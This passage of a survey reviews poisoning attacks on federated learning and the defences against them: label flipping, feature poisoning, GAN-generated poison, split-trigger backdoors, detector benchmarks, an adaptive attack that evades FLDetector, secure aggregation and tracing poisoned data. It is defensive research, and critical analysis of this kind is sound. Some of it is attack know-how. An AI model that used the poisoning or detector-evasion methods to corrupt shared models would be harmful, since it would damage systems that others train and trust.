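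### Three attacks on network traffic

*Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2025) compares label flipping, feature poisoning and VagueGAN on models that classify network traffic as benign or malicious. The experiments used two public datasets, CIC and UNSW, each with about a million records. Ten clients shared the training data, and one was malicious. With no attack, the global model was 96.8% accurate on CIC and 80.3% accurate on UNSW.

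For label flipping, the researchers swapped the labels "benign" and "malicious" on 1% to 25% of that client's records. For feature poisoning, they shuffled each column's values and measured the effect to find the column that mattered most to the classification, then replaced values in that column with randomly chosen ones and left the labels unchanged. The paper's text describes changing benign records, but the pseudocode changes malicious ones. The pseudocode also begins by replacing every value in the column with the average for its class, which would reveal the label.

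VagueGAN generates whole new records. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Model Consistency-Based Countermeasure to GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning*, designed it as a quiet way to lower accuracy on all classes. The attacker trains a generator and a discriminator on the malicious client's own data, as in PoiCGAN, but wants blurry, noisy results that keep the general statistics of the originals. Each generated example keeps the label of the example it replaces. The discriminator tries to maximise, and the generator to minimise,

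E[log((1 + κ)D(x))] + E[log(1 − (1 + κ)D(G(z)))]

Here E is the average over examples, D is the discriminator's score for how real an example looks, x is a real example, and G(z) is an example generated from random numbers z. The factor κ, between 0 and 1, is meant to weaken the discriminator so that noisier examples pass. In theory κ only rescales the scores, because replacing (1 + κ)D with D′ gives the standard formula, with the same ideal generator. Any extra noise presumably arises because real training doesn't reach that ideal.

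Sun, Gao and colleagues report that, on five image datasets, VagueGAN balanced damage and stealth better than earlier attacks. They also argue that its outputs are unusually consistent, which makes the attack detectable, and their defence looks for that consistency in each client's past models.

Nowroozi and colleagues found that VagueGAN was conspicuous on network traffic. Poisoning 1% of one client's records lowered accuracy to 19.6% on CIC and 17.6% on UNSW, with reported success rates of 97.5% and 98.7%. They conclude that feature poisoning is the most dangerous of the three attacks because it often succeeds while accuracy stays high. In their view, label flipping and VagueGAN fail because a server would notice the loss of accuracy.

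The table gives the CIC results for label flipping and feature poisoning. Some of the feature-poisoning figures appear only in a preprint of the study (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024), which describes the runs that the researchers counted as failures.

| Share of one client's records poisoned | Flipping: accuracy | Flipping: ASR | Feature poisoning: accuracy | Feature poisoning: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
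| 1% | 4.3% | 95.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |
| 2% | 5.4% | 94.6% | 26.9% | 28.1% |
| 3% | 96.8% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 5.8% |
| 4% | 94.9% | 5.4% | 86.1% | 86.2% |
| 5% | 77.4% | 22.9% | below 35% | below 36% |
| 7% | 12.6% | 87.2% | below 35% | below 36% |
| 10% | 3.2% | 96.7% | below 35% | below 36% |
| 15% | 4.5% | 95.4% | below 35% | below 36% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 87.2% | 74.3% | 77.6% |
| 25% | 92.0% | 8.0% | 96.8% | 96.7% |

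### Has the traffic model collapsed to one answer?

These results are hard to attribute to poisoning. One percent of one client's records is 0.1% of all the training data, or about 840 records. By the formula for the last layer, flipping that many labels moves the average gradient by at most about 0.0014H, where H is the greatest length of any feature vector. Yet accuracy fell to 4.3% with that many labels flipped, and was back at its original level when the attacker flipped three times as many. In the doodle study, by contrast, attacks were more successful when there was more poison.

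An accuracy of 4.3% is also odd in itself. Random guessing would get about half the records right, and reversing this model's answers would give an accuracy of 95.7%. A few hundred wrong labels could not plausibly cause a network to reverse nearly every answer when most of its training labels are correct.

A simpler explanation is that some of the models put almost every record in the same class. The clean model, the model with 3% flipped labels and the model with 25% feature poisoning all had an accuracy of 96.80%, while the model with 10% flipped labels had 3.20%. If 96.8% of the test records belong to one class, a model that always predicts that class scores 96.80%, and one that always predicts the other scores 3.20%. Neither version of the study gives the class proportions or the accuracy for each class, so this remains an inference. It cannot explain every run, since some accuracies,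 such as 77.4%, fall between these two figures.

The losses in the 2024 preprint point to the same weakness. A two-class model that gives both answers a probability of 50% has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.693. The clients' loss was 0.641 without an attack and about 0.736 with 1% flipped labels, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 53% and 48% for the right label. The models' predictions were close to 50/50, so a small shift could have changed the answers for thousands of records at once. If one class does make up 96.8% of the data, a model that ignored its input and predicted the class proportions would have a loss of only 0.14.

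Chance differences between training runs could easily produce such a shift. The researchers picked the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, at random from a range whose largest value is 99 times its smallest. They do not report repeated runs with the same amount of poison. On UNSW, the model's accuracy was 80.3% with clean data, 9.5% with 2% of labels flipped, and 88.2% with 10% flipped.

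The preprint describes an experiment with two clients and the 2025 version describes one with ten, yet the label-flipping and feature-poisoning figures that appear in both are the same to four decimal places. The same attack would poison 0.5% of all the data with two clients and 0.1% with ten. New training runs would almost certainly have given at least slightly different numbers, so the later paper probably reused the preprint's results.

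### What the success rates measure

For label flipping, Nowroozi and colleagues calculated the success rate by reversing every label in the test set and measuring accuracy again. In a two-class task, every answer that was wrong before now counts as right. The success rate is therefore 100% minus the accuracy and contains no separate information about the attack. In each row of the table, the two figures add up to almost exactly 100%.

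For feature poisoning, the researchers altered the important column in the test records, giving benign records the average value for malicious ones and vice versa. They do not say clearly whether the success rate for this attack counts right or wrong answers. It very likely counts right ones, because in the CIC runs with exact figures it differs from ordinary accuracy by at most 3.4 points, even in the failed runs. If it counted wrong answers, it would be hard to explain how the model in the 3% run got 95% of ordinary records wrong but 94% of the altered ones right.

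On this reading, a success rate of 96.3% means the model still classified 96.3% of the altered records correctly, which would be evidence that it resisted the attack. A model that gave every record the same answer would also score the same on ordinary and altered records, since changing a column would not affect its answer.

The preprint's definition of a successful attack makes the ranking almost inevitable. It counts an attack as successful if accuracy and the success rate are both at least 40%. Label flipping can meet that rule only if accuracy is between about 40% and 60%, because its accuracy and success rate add up to 100%. Feature poisoning meets it whenever the model is reasonably accurate. Even a model trained without poisoning might well meet it, but the researchers report no success rate for one.

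The study therefore does not establish that feature poisoning is more dangerous than label flipping. Sagduyu and colleagues' experiment with vehicle messages is better evidence that altered columns can do harm, because the success rate rose with the number of compromised vehicles. The VagueGAN results come from the same traffic models, and the paper does not explain how it calculates their success rate. It also contradicts itself about stealth, because its results section describes VagueGAN as easy to detect, while its discussion section describes it as better than label flipping at evading detection.

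### Training on randomly chosen features

As a defence, Nowroozi and colleagues used random deep feature selection, which they and other researchers had earlier applied to image forensics and network security. Before training, the server picks 50 or 400 features at random, keeps only those features of every input and trains the network on them. An attacker who does not know the selection may spend effort on a feature the model never uses.

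If the features were columns in a table, using a random half of them could work against an attack on a single column. It would omit the poisoned column half the time, although it would then also lose the most informative column. But the word "deep" suggests that the features are values from inside a network. One altered column can affect many of those values at once, so leaving some out would not reliably remove the poison.

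The researchers report that accuracy stayed high and the success rate fell for both selection sizes. If the success rate still measures accuracy on altered records, a lower value would mean that the defended model made more mistakes on them, which is the opposite of protection. For the drop to show protection, the paper would have to define the measure differently for this test, and it does not say that it does.

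It is also unclear how the defence fits into federated training, where the server does not hold the clients' records. The server either trains on its own dataset or tells the clients which features to use. In the second case, the malicious client would learn the selection before choosing what to poison.

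## Benchmarks and audits of detection methods

Most of the defences described so far were tested by their own designers, who also chose the attacks, datasets and rival methods. Zhang and colleagues built the FLPoison benchmark to run attacks and defences under the same conditions. It covers 15 attacks and 17 defences on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with data split evenly or unevenly across clients (using a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 for the uneven split) and two training procedures, which makes 2,040 combinations. Clients take a single training step per round in one procedure, FedSGD, and make several passes over their data in the other, as in federated averaging with equal weights.

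All clients take part in every round, and malicious clients poison about a third of their images. Zhang and colleagues classify eight of the attacks as pure model poisoning, five as hybrids, and only label flipping and BadNets as pure data poisoning. The table shows the results for those two and for DBA, the split-trigger attack, which they class as a hybrid because the attackers also enlarge their updates. Each figure is an average over the defences, the training procedures and both levels of unevenness.

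| Attack | MNIST: accuracy | MNIST: ASR | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CIFAR-10: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | 71.2% | – |
| Label flipping (source to target) | 91.5% | 26.6% | 70.1% | 9.1% |
| BadNets | 94.2% | 73.3% | 69.7% | 74.2% |
| DBA | 93.3% | 39.6% | 69.3% | 63.3% |

The backdoors succeeded far more often than label flipping, and both reduced accuracy by similarly small amounts. Label flipping's 9.1% success rate on CIFAR-10 may be close to the rate at which a model normally confuses the two classes. It is hard to tell whether the attack had any effect there without a success rate for an unattacked model.

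Uneven data had no consistent effect on attack success. On MNIST with FedSGD, it raised the success rate of BadNets from 50% to 90% but lowered that of DBA from 45% to 18%. On CIFAR-10, the changes were much smaller. In a separate test on MNIST, increasing the share of malicious clients from 10% to 48% raised the success rates of three backdoors by 4 to 37 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed.

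### Defences that stop one kind of attack and miss another

Zhang and colleagues give each defence's average over the eight model-poisoning attacks and over the other seven, but no results for individual pairs of attack and defence, so their figures don't show how well Krum, for example, handles label flipping alone. They do show that a defence can work well against forged updates and be nearly useless against poisoned data, or the reverse. The last column gives likely reasons, which the averages cannot confirm.

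| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning (MNIST; CIFAR-10) | ASR of data and hybrid attacks (MNIST; CIFAR-10) | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4%; 57.2% | 76.7%; 57.9% | No protection |
| Norm clipping | 77.9%; 65.4% | 75.6%; 54.5% | Shortens very long updates, but poisoned data can produce updates of ordinary length |
| Median | 72.5%; 68.8% | 42.4%; 54.5% | Ignores extreme values, but not a small shift shared by many clients |
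| FLTrust | 92.0%; 72.0% | 18.8%; 46.3% | Limits updates that disagree with the server's, but a client with a backdoor still trains mostly on correct data |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2%; 64.6% | 32.5%; 8.6% | Removes unusual updates entirely, but attackers can forge updates that look typical |
| FLAME | 76.6%; 67.4% | 22.2%; 17.9% | Combines clustering, clipping and noise |

On MNIST, Multi-Krum defended against model poisoning less well than plain averaging, but it more than halved the success of attacks that involve data. Norm clipping helped against model poisoning but not against attacks that involve data.

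Zhang and colleagues score each defence by adding the share of normal accuracy that the defended model keeps to 1 minus the attack success rate, so a perfect defence scores 2. The best two, FLAME and Multi-Krum, reached about 1.75 overall, and the best scores on uneven data were around 1.6. A model that keeps all its accuracy would also score 1.6 if the attack succeeded 40% of the time.

These results are also limited because they come from tests in which every client takes part in every round, whereas servers that train on phones pick a small sample each round. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoors in image and language models, used realistic participation and adaptive triggers and found failures in recent defences that earlier tests had missed.

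### Is a split trigger stronger?

In FLPoison, BadNets outperformed DBA on both datasets, although Xie and colleagues had reported that splitting a trigger made it more effective. The two comparisons used different numbers of attackers. Xie and colleagues compared four clients that each used a piece of the trigger with one client that used all of it. In FLPoison's BadNets runs, every malicious client uses the complete trigger.

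In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026) separated the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers, using 875 training runs on image classifiers. Adding attackers who all used the complete trigger raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average, depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed it by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when both attacks were tuned equally. Splitting helped when the pieces were in the corners of the image, but not in the compact layout that DBA uses.

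Lian and colleagues also found that the pieces work as triggers on their own. In models trained on pieces, the best single piece was typically 86% as successful as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence could therefore suppress the complete trigger and leave a working piece behind. They checked 15 papers that use DBA as a standard attack, and none had tested the pieces separately. In their own tests, Neural Cleanse weakened both the pieces and the complete trigger. But when the pieces were in the corners, the backdoor's success rate after this repair was 23 percentage points higher than that of a backdoor planted with a complete trigger.

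### Six faults in published evaluations

Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, reviewed 50 papers that propose or test defences. They identified six common faults and reran experiments to measure each one's effect. Most of the reruns used the trimmed mean, with 20% of clients sending forged updates to lower overall accuracy.

| Fault | How common | Result of the new tests |
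|---|---|---|
| An easy dataset | About 30% relied on MNIST | The attack cost at most two points of accuracy on MNIST with FedAvg, but up to 50% on CIFAR-10 |
| Evenly divided data | About 50% | On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy under attack was 80% with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and 59% with 0.1 |
| A slow training procedure | About 40% used FedSGD | On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81% with FedSGD, but only from 98% to 96% with FedAvg |
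| Few clients | Only 24% tested large populations of devices | With 342,477 Stack Overflow users as clients, the attack did nothing to a plain average when under 2% were malicious |
| Weak attacks | About 40% | A stronger attack lowered the 59% on Fashion-MNIST to 51% |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported results for individual clients | With one class dominating CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 48% overall but 27% when averaged over the classes |

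Test conditions can bias a benchmark in either direction. Easy datasets, data spread evenly across clients, and weak attacks make a defence look better than it is. Slow training and small client populations make an attack look stronger than it is, which can make a defence seem necessary when plain averaging would be enough.

These numbers do not apply directly to data poisoning, because Khan and colleagues forged updates instead of corrupting data. Their criteria still apply, with two adjustments. First, they class label flipping as a weak attack, which is fair if the attacker aims to lower overall accuracy, but a test of targeted flips should report accuracy on the attacked class. Second, a strong attack should mean one that adapts within the attacker's limits, for example by choosing which labels to flip or using inputs that honest clients lack.

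The evidence for earlier label-flipping detectors is mixed. The LFighter and AntiFLipper studies included tests on data divided very unevenly among clients, while Tolpegin and colleagues used only evenly divided data. All three studies used 100 clients or fewer, so none shows how the detectors would perform on a large population of phones.

### FLDetector and a client's next update

One of the defences that Khan and colleagues retested, FLDetector, compares each client with its own past. The server predicts a client's next update as

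predicted update = previous update + H · (θₜ − θₜ₋₁)

where θₜ and θₜ₋₁ are the current and previous global parameters. H estimates how much a gradient changes when the parameters move. The server calculates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that needs only a short history of earlier changes.

Suppose a client's last gradient for one parameter was 0.50, the parameter has since fallen by 0.10, and H is 2. The server predicts that the client's next gradient will be 0.50 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.30. If the client sends 0.32, the error is 0.02; if it sends 0.80, the error is 0.50. The server averages each client's errors over recent rounds to get a suspicion score, then uses a statistical test to decide whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups, removes the one with the higher scores and restarts training.

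FLDetector relies on malicious clients sending inconsistent updates, but training on poisoned data does not necessarily make updates inconsistent. In softmax regression, a label affects the gradient only through the term −e_yhᵀ, which stays the same from round to round because the input h is fixed. A client that flips its labels once and then trains normally has a different gradient from an otherwise identical honest client, but both gradients change by the same amount when the parameters change, so the server can predict them equally well. This exact result does not extend to deep networks, where h changes during training, and Khan and colleagues' tests used forged updates, so they do not show how well FLDetector would detect poisoned data there.

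Against forged updates, FLDetector made no errors on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, even when images or labels were slightly altered. On FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters divided by writer, it missed every attacker. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the wide differences between honest writers' updates, which made the malicious ones harder to distinguish.

They also designed an attack for clients that know how FLDetector works. The attackers calculate the server's prediction and add a deviation about as large as the average client's prediction error. When 20% of clients were malicious and training used FedSGD, FLDetector missed every attacker on MNIST and flagged 45% of the honest clients. On Fashion-MNIST, it missed 30% of the attackers and flagged 62% of the honest clients. With FedAvg, it flagged fewer honest clients, at most 17% across four datasets, but missed at least two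 thirds of the attackers.

FLDetector also needs to see the same clients repeatedly, so it does not suit training on phones that may take part only once.

### GShield and FLAegis

Two newer detectors, GShield and FLAegis, do not require the number of malicious clients as an input. Both are presented as defences against poisoning in general, but label flipping is the only data attack they were tested against.

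GShield takes its baseline from the clients' last-layer gradients in early rounds that it assumes to be free of attackers. If μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the honest group's similarity scores in those rounds, it later accepts a client with score s only if

|s − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed cut-off.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 clients, half of which took part in each round, and a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5. They made between 5% and 25% of the clients malicious. The largest gain was on CIC-Darknet2020, a set of network-traffic records. With five attack-free rounds and 25% of clients malicious, GShield kept recall on the attacked class at 76.8%, while Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and FLAME fell below 1%. On Fashion-MNIST, recall under the same settings was 92.3% with GShield and 80.5% to 88.8% with the others.

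Some of the comparisons look unstable. With five attack-free rounds on CIC-Darknet2020, the trimmed mean had a recall of 14.6% when 5% of clients were malicious and 76.0% when 10% were. Doubling the number of attackers should not help the model, so chance may explain much of the difference between methods.

FLAegis needs no attack-free rounds. Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues (2025), in *FLAegis*, describe these steps:

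1. The server divides the range of parameter values into 45 equal bands and replaces each parameter in a client's model with the symbol for its band. This removes tiny differences and is meant to make larger ones stand out.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of converted models.
3. It applies spectral clustering, which can estimate the number of groups from the similarities. If there is more than one, it splits the clients into two groups and discards the smaller.
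4. For each parameter, it estimates how the remaining clients' values are distributed and uses the most common value instead of the average.

The third step assumes that fewer than half of the clients are malicious. If attackers were the majority, the server would discard the honest clients.

Mármol Campos and colleagues tested FLAegis on 50 FEMNIST writers, who on average had examples of 47 of the 62 characters. Under label flipping, FLAegis classified every client correctly, whether 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of them were malicious. Final accuracy was 83% to 84%, close to the 84.5% that plain averaging reached without an attack. They did not report accuracy on individual characters, so the results would not show damage to a single class.

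### False alarms against honest clients

FLAegis misclassified honest clients most often when there were no attackers. It classified only 76% to 82% of clients correctly in that setting, wrongly flagging 9 to 12 of the 50, probably because its clustering separated writers with unusual handwriting or an unusual mix of characters. The model's overall accuracy hardly fell, but that figure does not show how well the model worked for the writers whose updates were excluded.

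Detection accuracy can also make a poor detector look useful. When 10% of clients sent updates forged with the min-max attack, FLAegis classified 72.6% of clients correctly, while a detector that never flagged anyone would have scored 90%.

Sameera and colleagues report no false-alarm rate for GShield, although its design guarantees some false alarms. In the early rounds it always splits the clients into two groups and keeps only the larger, denser one, so it discards honest updates even when nobody is attacking. It then estimates its baseline for normal behaviour without those updates. If the later cut-off were 1.96 standard deviations, GShield would also reject about 5% of honest updates even if their distribution matched the baseline exactly.

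The share of honest clients that a detection method excludes also depends on how evenly the data is distributed across clients. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, LFighter excluded no honest clients when the distribution was even, but 28% of them when it was severely uneven.

Even a low false-positive rate can mean that most flagged clients are honest. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It flags 9 attackers and about 50 honest clients, so roughly five in six flagged clients are honest. This problem is much less visible in tests where 20% or 40% of clients are malicious.

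Some training methods make honest clients look suspicious by enlarging their updates. In q-fair training, a client multiplies its update by its loss raised to the power q, so that the model improves most for the people it serves worst. If q is 1, a client with a loss of 2 multiplies its update by four times as much as one with a loss of 0.5. A defence therefore cannot tell an underserved client from an attacker by the length of its update. *FUSE* (2026), a defence designed for this setting, uses a small trusted dataset to judge the direction of updates as well as their length. It rejected between 0% and 9.7% of honest submissions from clients with high losses.

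A false alarm can harm a client beyond the loss of one round's contribution. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) lists damage to the client's reputation, exclusion from later projects and lost payments. False alarms can also harm the shared model. Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover, which rebuilds a poisoned model after the server has removed the clients it considers malicious. When the server missed 30% of the attackers and removed 30% of the honest clients, the rebuilt FEMNIST model reached 67% accuracy, compared with 82% without an attack.

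### Attack types missing from the benchmarks

FLPoison's 15 attacks include no clean-label attacks, attacks that use a hidden channel, feature poisoning, or generated images such as VagueGAN's. Mármol Campos and colleagues describe clean-label attacks as harder to detect than attacks that use wrong labels, but do not test any. Sameera and colleagues leave even backdoors to future work.

Good results against "data poisoning" in these studies therefore apply to wrong labels and, in FLPoison, to triggers that come with wrong labels. Multi-Krum's 8.6% success rate on CIFAR-10, for instance, is little evidence of how it would handle feature collision. FLPoison's attackers poison about a third of their images, whereas a clean-label attacker may alter only a few, which could leave the update much closer to an honest one. The effect of so few images might also be lost in averaging. The benchmarks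 therefore don't show whether clean-label poison is harder to detect than wrong labels, or which does more damage for a given risk of detection.

To add a hidden-channel attack, a benchmark would have to start from image files, include the software that converts them, and record what a person labelling the files would see. MNIST supplies grey values and CIFAR-10 supplies red, green and blue values at the size the network expects, so neither has a transparency layer to discard or a large picture to shrink. For detectors that examine only updates, tests with visible wrong labels may be a reasonable substitute, since a full-contrast hidden donut labelled "circle" produces the same gradient as a visible donut with that label. Such tests cannot measure how often a check on the files would catch the hidden picture, or how many harmless files it would reject.

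## Evidence from large-scale and deployed systems

Many of the experiments described so far gave the attacker control of 10% to 50% of the clients. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) asked how many clients an attacker could control in a real system and how much damage the attacker could do. They studied only untargeted attacks, which aim to lower overall accuracy.

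### How many phones an attacker could control

Google's Gboard keyboard had about a billion installations, so a quarter of its clients would be 250 million phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that a realistic attacker could poison the data on at most 0.1% of the clients in a phone network. They set the limit for tampering with updates at 0.01%, because that requires breaking into each phone's software.

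For a billion phones, these limits still allow a million devices, which would cost $25 million to buy at the paper's price of about $25 per phone, and 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million. The attacker could instead rent or build a network of hijacked phones, but would have to evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that someone with that much access could use it for bank fraud or ransomware instead.

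The limits are expert judgements based on surveys and a 2020 workshop at Google, not measurements of real attacks. Two of the four authors worked at Google, so they knew production systems well but had a stake in the answer. The limits depend on the assumption that the operator blocks fake accounts, which rules out the sybils that FoolsGold targets. *XFED* (2026) argues that silent malware is a more realistic way than fake accounts to gain a significant share of clients.

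### Malicious clients in a typical round

In the largest simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients per round. If 0.1% of the clients are malicious, there are 34 of them, and the expected number in a round is

50 × 34/34,000 = 0.05

If 0.1% of clients are malicious and each round samples 50 clients at random, the chance that a round includes no malicious clients is about 0.999⁵⁰, or 95%. A malicious client appears in about one round in 20 and supplies 2% of that round's updates. Two or more appear together in only about one round in 840. Over 500 rounds, malicious clients send about 25 of the 25,000 updates, and honest clients have many rounds in between to undo the effect of those updates.

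Larger rounds spread the same influence more evenly. With 5,000 phones per round, about five would be malicious, but they would still supply only 0.1% of the updates.

### What data poisoning achieved

Shejwalkar and colleagues gave each malicious client a large mislabelled dataset. To build it, they pooled the malicious clients' examples, added noisy copies and flipped the labels, either by reversing the class numbering or by choosing the label to which a stand-in model assigned the lowest probability.

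When 0.1% of clients were malicious and the server took a plain average of client updates, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 85.3% on a table of shopping records. For FEMNIST, the paper reports a loss of two percentage points in its introduction but about five in its results section. Norm clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept the loss to one point or less. Norm clipping needs much less computation than the other two.

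Limiting the size of each client's dataset also worked well. An average FEMNIST client had about 20 examples, while each malicious client in the main test had 20,000. When the researchers limited malicious clients to 100 times the average dataset size, the attack had a negligible effect on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, even with plain averaging of updates and 1% of clients malicious. Larger mislabelled datasets produce updates with larger norms, so the cap limits each client's influence on the model. The training software can enforce the cap because this attacker controls the phone's data but not its software.

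The results are less reassuring than they look, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, so any later drop in accuracy does not count. They also simulated small populations, with 1,000 clients on CIFAR-10, where 0.1% was a single client.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a backdoor trigger or an attack on one class has succeeded. According to the paper's appendix, simple label flipping can plant a backdoor despite state-of-the-art defences. The paper's conclusion that phone networks are highly robust therefore applies only to untargeted attacks.

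### Backdoors under random sampling

Later studies have adopted similar conditions. The *BadSampler* attack (2024), for example, was tested within Shejwalkar and colleagues' parameter ranges. Chen, Zhao and colleagues extended the question to backdoors in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026). They simulated 100 clients, of which 1% to 10% were malicious, and picked ten at random each round. Clients had uneven data and different computing power, and some lost their connection before sending an update. The attackers could not enlarge their updates, and the server used plain federated averaging.

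Many experiments fix the number of attackers in each round, which can require an implausible number of compromised clients. If ten of 100 clients are sampled each round, an attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four attackers in the sample in 99% of rounds.

Chen and colleagues also calculate that an attack has a 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, chance of lasting five rounds in a row. This is the chance that the server picks one particular client in all five rounds. If ten of the 100 clients are malicious, the chance that the server picks at least one of them in every round is about 13%.

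Under idealised conditions, several backdoors succeeded almost every time on many of the six datasets. Results varied widely under more realistic conditions. On a table of hospital records, the edge-case attack still worked consistently, but the split trigger, model replacement and Neurotoxin did much worse. Several attacks kept high success rates on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets.

Chen and colleagues averaged the attack's success rate over the last tenth of the rounds, because the rate in the final round alone can reflect a brief peak. On a table of purchases, the split trigger reached a high success rate with one particular share of malicious clients, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at that same share, which a server operator would probably have noticed.

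Random sampling therefore makes backdoors less reliable but does not remove them. The simulation is still very different from a phone network, because even its smallest attacker controlled 1% of the clients, ten times Shejwalkar and colleagues' limit for data poisoning.

### One hospital in ten

In a consortium of ten equally large hospitals, all ten normally take part in every round, so one malicious hospital supplies 10% of every average. That is 100 times the combined share of the malicious phones in the example above. Over 500 rounds the hospital sends 500 updates, whereas the server would pick any one of the 34,000 phones less than once on average.

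Shejwalkar and colleagues consider tampering with updates unrealistic among organisations, because they have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. In a test of data poisoning with 50 organisations, they corrupted the data of a small share of the organisations' customers or patients. Accuracy fell negligibly, whether the poisoned records were spread evenly or concentrated in a few organisations. This does not show what happens when, in a group of ten, one organisation corrupts all its data.

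Label flipping by a tenth of the clients did some harm in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments but none in the doodle study, where the malicious client held few of the circle drawings. A hospital with a 10% weight in training could damage the model's performance on a rare disease far out of proportion to that weight if it treated most of the cases, because it would then hold most of the examples.

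Contracts may deter a hospital from cheating, but they do not stop a dishonest employee or an outsider from altering its records. Hospitals can, however, inspect their own files and agree to outside audits. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that clean-label poisoning becomes relevant where organisations check their users' data.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Secure aggregation lets a server calculate the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. The method in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) uses random masks that cancel in the sum.

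Suppose three clients have updates of 4, 7 and 2, and all arithmetic is done modulo 100, so 119 becomes 19 and −11 becomes 89. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number: 30 for clients 1 and 2, 85 for clients 1 and 3, and 12 for clients 2 and 3. In each pair, the lower-numbered client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Client | Update | Calculation | Value sent to the server |
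|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 + 30 + 85 | 19 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 − 30 + 12 | 89 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 − 85 − 12 | 5 |

The server adds 19, 89 and 5 to get 113, which is 13 modulo 100, the correct sum. It cannot learn anything about a client's update from a single masked value. Real updates have many parameters, which clients round to whole numbers before masking them.

If client 1 loses its connection, the server has only 89 + 5 = 94, and client 1's masks no longer cancel. To prepare for this, the clients give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets. The remaining clients then send the server enough pieces to reconstruct the missing masks, 30 and 85. Adding these to 94 gives 209, which becomes 9, the sum of 7 and 2. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client also adds a private mask, because otherwise the server could read an update that was late rather than lost.

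*Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) describes a version of secure aggregation that tolerates a third of the devices dropping out and less than doubles the amount of data sent. The masks that hide individual updates from the server also hide poisoned ones. If one client trained on flipped labels and its update changed from 2 to 6, the server would receive a sum of 17 instead of 13, but could not tell which client had caused the change.

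### Defences that still work

Most of the defences that Khan and colleagues reviewed process updates before the server combines them. Ordinary secure aggregation blocks the defences that compare or inspect individual updates.

| Defence | What the server needs | With ordinary secure aggregation |
|---|---|---|
| Krum, median, trimmed mean, FLTrust | Each client's update | Does not work |
| FoolsGold, LFighter, FLDetector, GShield, FLAegis | Each client's update, in some cases over many rounds | Does not work |
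| Norm clipping | The length of each update | Works if clients prove the length |
| Added noise | The sum of the updates | Works |
| Trigger reconstruction, BaFFLe, tests on a root set | The global model | Works |

Some of the blocked methods can be rebuilt with heavier cryptography, as FLAME does. Tests of the global model need suitable data, and *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that the server may have none. A failed test also does not identify the attacker. A phone network can discard the round and pick other clients, but a hospital consortium will have the same ten members in the next round.

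Clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to prove that their updates are within a size limit without revealing the updates. In *RoFL* (2021), each client sends a commitment to every parameter, which is a sealed value that the server cannot read and the client cannot change. The client then proves that the sealed values keep either the length of the whole update or its largest single change within the limit.

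For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client had to send 75 megabytes to prove that the overall length of its update was within the limit, 72 times as much as the plain update. Proving that each single change was within its limit took 51 megabytes. If the proof of length grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a model with 100 million parameters would require about 29 gigabytes per client per round.

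Checking only a random sample of parameters can reduce the work of enforcing the limit on single changes. RoFL assumes that a successful attack must push at least 0.5% of the parameters past the limit, and accepts a one in 100 million chance of missing such an attack. A sample of about 3,700 parameters is then enough for a model of any size, because the chance that it contains none of the parameters past the limit is at most about 0.995³⁷⁰⁰, which is just below one in 100 million.

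*Armadillo* (2025) notes that the papers on RoFL and a similar system, ACORN-detect, claim that these systems protect clients' privacy even from a malicious server but give no formal proof.

*Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) lists other things that clients could prove, including that they carried out a training step correctly. Such a proof would stop model replacement, because the attacker could no longer multiply the update, but it would not stop label flipping, because a client can carry out the step correctly on wrong labels.

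### Tracing a harmful prediction with UTrace

*UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) is a method for finding the source of poisoned data after someone notices a wrong prediction. It is designed for systems where data owners split their encrypted data among a few servers, which train the model together without being able to read the data, and not for federated averaging.

UTrace measures how strongly each training example pushed the model towards the wrong prediction. At several points during training, the system saves the gradient of every example. Later, it calculates the gradient for the misclassified input with its wrong label and compares the two by cosine similarity. The score of a training example z for the misclassified input ẑ is

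I(z, ẑ) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(gₜ(z), gₜ(ẑ))

where gₜ is the gradient at saved point t and ηₜ is the learning rate at that point. An owner's score is the average of their k highest-scoring examples. In the image tests, k was 32.

Averaging only the highest scores keeps clean data from masking the poison. Suppose 50 of an owner's 5,000 pictures are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest score 0.1. The average over all 5,000 is 0.108, barely above an honest owner's 0.1, but the average over the top 32 is 0.9.

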